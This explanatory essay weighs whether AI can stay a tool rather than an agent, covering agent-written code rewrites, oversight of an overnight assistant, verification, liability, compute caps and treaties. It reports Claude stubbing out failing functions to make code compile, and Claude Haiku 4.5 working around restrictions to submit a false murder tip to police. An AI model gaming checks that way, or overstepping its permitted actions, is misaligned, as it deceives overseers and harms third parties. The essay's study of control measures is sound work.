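Language models were at first close to Karnofsky's picture. Developers trained them to predict the next word in a text, and early chatbots only gave people answers. In April 2023, Ben West asked in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* whether anyone could yet judge who had been right. Developers then connected the models to other software and used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for actions that succeed. By 2026 the models were working as agents on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

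Karnofsky was right that general systems could work as tools, and such tools came before agents, but people then turned them into agents, as Gwern had predicted. Training systems to act as agents mattered less than Gwern had expected, since he later remarked on how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

Programmers have felt the economic pull toward agents most strongly. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew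 the code would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, then monitored the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point Claude interpreted an instruction to make the code compile as allowing it to replace the failing functions with empty ones. Other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner read a lot of the code too, but the change added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,500 hours to read it, or more than a year of full-time work. Requiring a person to read every line would have used up the time saved. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

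He counts 19 new bugs, all since fixed, and 128 old ones that the new version removes. Lockwood (2026) is more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, and points out that the story helps support Anthropic's valuation. On 27 July, more than ten weeks after Sumner merged the new code, Bun still had no official release in Rust. It also had 2,475 unresolved proposed changes from its automated account, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Anthropic had been shipping the new version inside its own coding product since June, so it does work. But the growing backlog suggests agents were proposing changes faster than people could deal with them, as Amdahl's law would predict.

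GitHub kept people more involved when it rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says such a large rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists the project among recent rewrites by large companies, including Shopify and X, and argues that AI has changed the economics of software engineering.

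The two projects produced similar amounts of Rust, but GitHub's took about nine times as long. Human review can't explain all of the difference, because GitHub also replaced the old code piece by piece while still releasing new versions. If Toub is right that GitHub couldn't have afforded the rewrite without agents, people can stay closely involved in such work and still gain a lot from using agents. But a competitor who cared only about speed would choose Sumner's method.

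Both jobs suited agents unusually well, since the old program defined the right answer and tests could check the new one. But agents can also write software from scratch. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed agents to write about a million lines in five months, starting without any human-written code. Each engineer handled about 3.5 batches of changes a day, or some 2,300 lines. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would have needed nearly six hours a day to read them all, so full human review was just about possible.

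### Keeping tools as tools

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagrees with Gwern. He thinks most of the intelligence comes from static prediction, and that an agent is a specialised predictor. If he is right, people could give up agents and keep most of the ability. His view fits the way developers built language models, training them first on an enormous amount of text prediction and then to act. But it also makes a ban on agents harder to enforce, because anyone who has the predictor can turn it into an agent with fairly little extra work.

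Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that is non-agentic by design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

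Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. It could do this at machine speed, which would remove most of the human delay that Gwern describes. Its estimate would also be the kind of number Aguirre wants, though someone would still need a reason to trust that estimate. But people would set a threshold instead of making the decisions, and the economy would still run on agents. The guardrail is therefore a better answer to the danger of agents than to the claim that tools can't compete with them.

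Aguirre concedes much of Gwern's case. If pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to raise the others, a developer can drift towards AGI by improving a tool. He also told Clearer Thinking that markets mostly push towards systems that are general, capable and autonomous. He sees some pressure the other way, because smaller and more specialised models cost less to run, but these models can still act by themselves. He argues that companies won't choose tools on their own, so governments must require them to, as they have required safeguards for other major technologies.

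Karnofsky had similarly said in 2012 that if people were likely to build agents in a race for power, the right response was security measures to stop them. Gwern concedes that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". So all three accept that people will want agents, and the disagreement is over how long a law could hold agents back.

In June 2026 Theia Vogel, a language model researcher, argued that a society restricted to tools would lose to societies of agents. A law in one country can't resolve this objection. Aguirre could answer that the rivals would lose too, since he expects powerful agents to absorb power from the people who build them. But that wouldn't protect the society with tools, which would then have to deal with the agents.

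A reply to Vogel needs either tools that can compete with agents or an agreement that covers every country able to build agents. Narrow autonomous systems might be enough for some kinds of defence, such as finding and repairing software flaws. They are less likely to be enough for strategy or research, where the work is broad and waiting for people is a bigger disadvantage.

An agreement would also get harder to keep as tools improved. In the earlier example, where people took 10% of the time at the start and machines did the rest 100 times faster, a country that broke the agreement and removed people from the work would go 12 times faster. If the machines were 1,000 times faster, it would go 112 times faster. Aguirre's cap on computation would help if it kept machines slow enough to limit that gain and other countries could detect a breach before the faster country got far ahead.

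## A personal assistant and the rules meant to keep AI a tool

Aguirre accepts that markets push developers towards agents, so his proposal depends on rules to counter that pressure. A personal assistant is a good test of those rules because he would allow a limited one. In July 2025 Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, described a less limited one to him. Greenberg imagined connecting the best language model of the day to his own email, bank account and Twitter, telling it to find a way to make him money, and going to sleep. By morning it might have done 20,000 things, and Greenberg asked how he would even check whether he was happy with them.

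Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that the assistant would almost certainly have done something Greenberg didn't approve of. An instruction to make money leaves out everything else Greenberg cares about, such as staying within the law. Aguirre saw two ways to avoid this problem. The assistant could know Greenberg's preferences in enormous detail, which would require solving alignment, or Greenberg could watch it work, redirect it and stop it in time.

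### Checking 20,000 actions

20,000 actions over an eight-hour night is one every 1.44 seconds. Greenberg would need about 56 hours to check them all at ten seconds each.

Suppose the assistant makes one serious error per 10,000 actions, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one serious error in a night of 20,000 actions is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Greenberg could check a random 200 actions in half an hour, but he would find a serious error only about 2% of the time. To reduce the risk to 1% a night, the error rate would have to fall to about one in two million actions.

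This is why Aguirre wants guarantees to be quantified and backed by evidence. Keep The Future Human takes the idea from safety cases, documents in which other safety-critical industries publish figures such as the mean time between failures, along with the evidence for those figures. For Greenberg's assistant, the mean time between serious failures would be four hours.

Supplying the reason is harder. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in two million, the developer would need about six million actions without a serious error, or 300 nights like Greenberg's. Even then, the number would apply only to similar work, and an assistant told to make money may do things that nobody tested. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful here because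 a model that misunderstands a law once will probably repeat the mistake throughout the night.

A limit on the damage is easier to guarantee. Greenberg could give the assistant a separate account with $200 in it and have his bank refuse anything more. He would then know the most it could spend without relying on the model's good behaviour, because the bank's software would enforce the limit. He could also require the assistant to get his approval before paying anyone new or agreeing to a contract. If 50 of the 20,000 actions needed approval and each took him two minutes, he would spend an hour and forty minutes on them. But the bank can't limit what the emails say, and someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval.

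### Claude on real websites

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the task of making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and performing them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

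CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because forgetting an item would block a useful action instead of allowing a harmful one.

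Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, said the company had discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay seems to have come from the company not noticing them. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and no investigator had received it.

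Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Greenberg's bank limit, cutting access works however the model behaves.

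A few incidents don't give a failure rate, because that also depends on how many actions Claude took without trouble. The delay in detection is more informative. Anthropic employs people to study how its models behave, and it still took about two months to notice a false report to the police. Someone checking an overnight log before work would probably do worse.

### What a proof can guarantee

Aguirre hopes to get stronger guarantees from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Such a proof can cover every possible input, including when there are too many to test. For example, a program that reads a 16-byte message has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 10²² years. In 2025 Aguirre thought formal verification was possible only for simple properties of quite short programs. He expected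 AI to extend it to more complex software, including the "wrappers" that connect a model to the outside world, and perhaps to AI itself.

Such proofs take experts a long time to write. Verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years. Each proof also covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program's answers are correct. A proof about conventional software doesn't show what an AI model connected to it will do.

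Someone could prove that the wrapper around Greenberg's assistant never sends a payment above $200 without his approval. This proof would be valuable because it would hold even if the model tried to work around the limit. Nobody could prove that the assistant's emails are honest, since nobody knows how to define honesty precisely enough for a computer to check. A verified wrapper could also have stopped Claude from submitting the police form, but only if someone had thought to include a rule against it.

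Aguirre hopes AI will write the proofs, so his guarantees may come from the kind of system he wants to restrict. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a fairly small program can check it step by step. People still have to make sure that the proven statement is the one they intended.

### Standards and liability

Aguirre would require every AI system to be controllable, with further requirements depending on the system's properties. The appendixes to *Keep The Future Human* count how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has in strong form. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a model does best, which OpenAI's o3 does and GPT-4 doesn't. An assistant built on GPT-4 would therefore be strong only in autonomy and generality. Its developer would have to register it with a national authority, then get approval for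 a safety case and independent audits before releasing it.

An assistant built on o3, or on almost any leading model of 2026, would be strong in all three. Its developer would need approval before training it. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level and include an off-switch that nobody could remove. The appendices flatly prohibit only models that exceed the compute caps, so an AGI could in principle pass through the Gates, but no developer can currently give the required guarantee.

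Aguirre would change liability law first because regulation takes time. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes strict, joint and several liability for systems with all three properties. If Greenberg's assistant emailed false claims about an investment and a stranger lost $50,000, the stranger would have to show under ordinary negligence law that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Under strict liability, the stranger would only have to show that the system caused the loss. Joint and several liability would let the stranger claim the whole sum from either the model's maker or the company that hosts it, and the two would then divide the cost between them.

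Under Aguirre's proposal, developers could escape strict liability through safe harbours for systems that are small, weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable. He gives a "capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant" as an example of a weak system. But the appendices define "weak" as roughly below expert level at the tasks a system is meant to do. An assistant is therefore less likely to qualify the better it does its job, and one that manages a calendar as well as an excellent secretary would not qualify. It might qualify as narrow, but not if it also answers email, pays bills and books travel.

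Liability also does little to prevent errors that cause no damage. The false tip in Philadelphia cost almost nothing, so even strict liability would have given Anthropic little financial reason to prevent it. A disaster, on the other hand, could cost more than the company owns. Aguirre concedes that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He would make executives personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous work before it causes harm.

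### Who decides what counts as passive

A developer who wants a safe harbour would write a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor it has accredited would approve or reject. Groups of companies would work with nonprofits and government agencies to define the terms. If a developer hadn't claimed a safe harbour in advance, a court would decide after the harm occurred. "Not very autonomous" would therefore start as the developer's own claim, in terms the industry had helped define. Outside approval is a check on that claim only if the auditors can test the system themselves and don't depend on its developer for future work.

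Users can also change a system after they buy it. To count as passive, a model must have very little ability to act without human involvement, "even under modest modification". Greenberg makes such a modification in his example when he connects a chatbot to his accounts. Hobbyists did much the same to GPT-4 within weeks of its release in 2023, using a program called AutoGPT, although the program worked poorly. Yet the appendices list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy.

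The effect of this safe harbour depends on what "modest" means. If it includes adding a short piece of software, hardly any capable general model is passive, and even the question-answering oracles that Aguirre wants to allow would lose the protection. If it doesn't, a developer could sell a passive model that a customer quickly turns into an agent. Aguirre's strict liability wouldn't apply to that customer, because it covers the companies that create and host models but not the people who use them.

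A company that hosts its own model can watch for such changes and close accounts, but not once it has published the model for anyone to download. Aguirre would not exempt open models from safety rules, and he wants regulators to assume that people will strip out any safeguard they can. He told Clearer Thinking that open models had basically been fine so far, but that releasing an autonomous, expert-level one would be disastrous. He doubts anyone knows where the threshold is and worries that developers will cross it before they realise.

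### Compute caps

Aguirre wants compute caps in case standards and liability fail. Keep The Future Human sets them at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second when a system is running. The speed limit is very roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A system running at that limit would take about four months to reach the cap on total operations.

The speed limit would not constrain Greenberg's assistant. If each action took 10¹⁶ operations, enough for a very large model to read and write several thousand words, an assistant acting once every 1.44 seconds would run at about 1/14,000 of the limit. It can do far more than its owner could check while using very little computation. Aguirre calls the caps a blunt instrument and intends them mainly to prevent superintelligence.

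In March 2025 no developer had reached the cap, though Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, was nearly halfway to it. Leading developers rarely publish their totals, so the public can't be sure whether any model has passed the cap by late 2026. One probably has, since a training run 2.2 times the size of Grok 3's would be enough. Aguirre's counting method makes this even more likely, because if one model generates training data for another, the second model's total includes the computation that went into the first. A cap at the original level might therefore force companies to withdraw models that people already use, which would be much harder politically than stopping future ones.

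Better algorithms would weaken the cap over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation image-recognition programs needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, the cap would have to fall about fivefold between March 2025 and the end of 2026 to keep out the same abilities. The new cap, 2 × 10²⁶, would be less than half of what Grok 3 used. Aguirre admits that a computation limit wouldn't be useful for very long under this trend.

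His plan for enforcement relies on the chips. They could need regular permission from a regulator to keep running, so the regulator could shut down a model by withholding permission. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to signed messages. Light travels 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Few companies would have to cooperate, because ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

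### The harms that remain

None of these rules would stop someone from using a permitted tool to hurt people. To keep tools from being used for weapons, Aguirre proposes better safeguards, backed by limits on what developers can release publicly. He would also regulate some narrow tools, such as an expert virology system that only answers questions, more strictly than their properties suggest. These restrictions conflict with his wish to spread power more widely, since they leave the strongest tools with a few companies and governments. He suggests that public and nonprofit developers could partly address this.

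Aguirre proposes countering impersonation with laws that restrict AI systems from posing as people and hold developers liable, and with watermarks and records that trace a claim back to its source. A trustworthy record could show which camera a video came from but not whether the scene was staged, and a scammer can use software that adds no watermark.

Aguirre wants to support people who lose work by giving everyone a basic income or a share of assets. He also likes the idea of paying royalties to the people whose writing and pictures trained the models. The royalties would be small for most people. Even $100 billion a year, shared among five billion internet users, would come to $20 each. Taxes on AI companies, paid into a public fund that owns shares in them, could raise more if the companies did well.

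Aguirre's remedy for manipulation is a loyal assistant that owes its user a fiduciary duty, as a lawyer does a client. A court can't punish software, so the duty would have to fall on the provider, which may earn money from advertisers who want to influence the user. He expects assistants to become less loyal by default, so he would have public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies provide them.

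Loyalty wouldn't fix Greenberg's assistant, though, because a loyal assistant might mislead a stranger to make Greenberg money. Lawyers also put their clients first, but courts and professional rules limit what they may do for a client. A loyal assistant would need similar limits, and Aguirre says assistants should have limits that depend on their use and risk.

### An Apollo project and a deal with China

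Some Americans want a "Manhattan project" to build AGI before China does. Aguirre thinks this would hardly speed up AGI, because companies are already spending so much on it, and that it would provoke China into a similar project. He instead proposes an Apollo project for controllable, secure AI. Keep The Future Human suggests that the US government could pay for chips with built-in security, ways to prove that an AI system has features such as an off-switch, a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, and scientific research that uses AI.

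But the project doesn't remove the reason to race to AGI. A government that expects AGI to bring enormous power could pay for both the project and the race, just as the US paid for Moon landings and nuclear missiles at the same time. The project can replace a race only if the government has already decided that it doesn't want AGI.

Aguirre thinks both the US and China could reach that decision for selfish reasons. If each government believed it would lose control of a superintelligence, it would stop its own companies from building one, whatever it thought of the other country. The two could then agree to stop everyone else. He compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which needed the support of both the US and the Soviet Union, and he sees AI chips as a scarce resource like uranium. He says his "job one" is to persuade decision-makers that controllable superintelligence isn't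 coming.

Persuasion may not be enough, because a government could accept most of Aguirre's argument about risk and still race to build AGI. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a government thinks losing control of AGI would be ten times as bad as winning the race would be good. If its rival stays out, building AGI is worth the risk only if the chance of controlling it is above 10/11, or about 91%. A government that puts the chance at 50% should therefore welcome a limit that binds both sides. But if it expects the rival to build AGI anyway, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster, and even a small chance of control becomes a reason to build it first.

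Each side must therefore be able to check on the other. Under the plan in the appendices of *Keep The Future Human*, the US would first pause training runs above the cap and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would later receive reports directly from the chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but expresses more optimism about domestic regulation than about restraint between countries.

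The nuclear treaty is a weak precedent because it let the US and the Soviet Union keep their own weapons, while Aguirre is asking the two leading powers to give something up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent, since both superpowers renounced an entire class of weapons. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build a huge biological weapons programme. Large training runs should be easier to detect than germs, since a run at the cap would currently need about 100,000 H100 chips for four months. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year, though, the same result would need only about 1,000 of those chips after five years.
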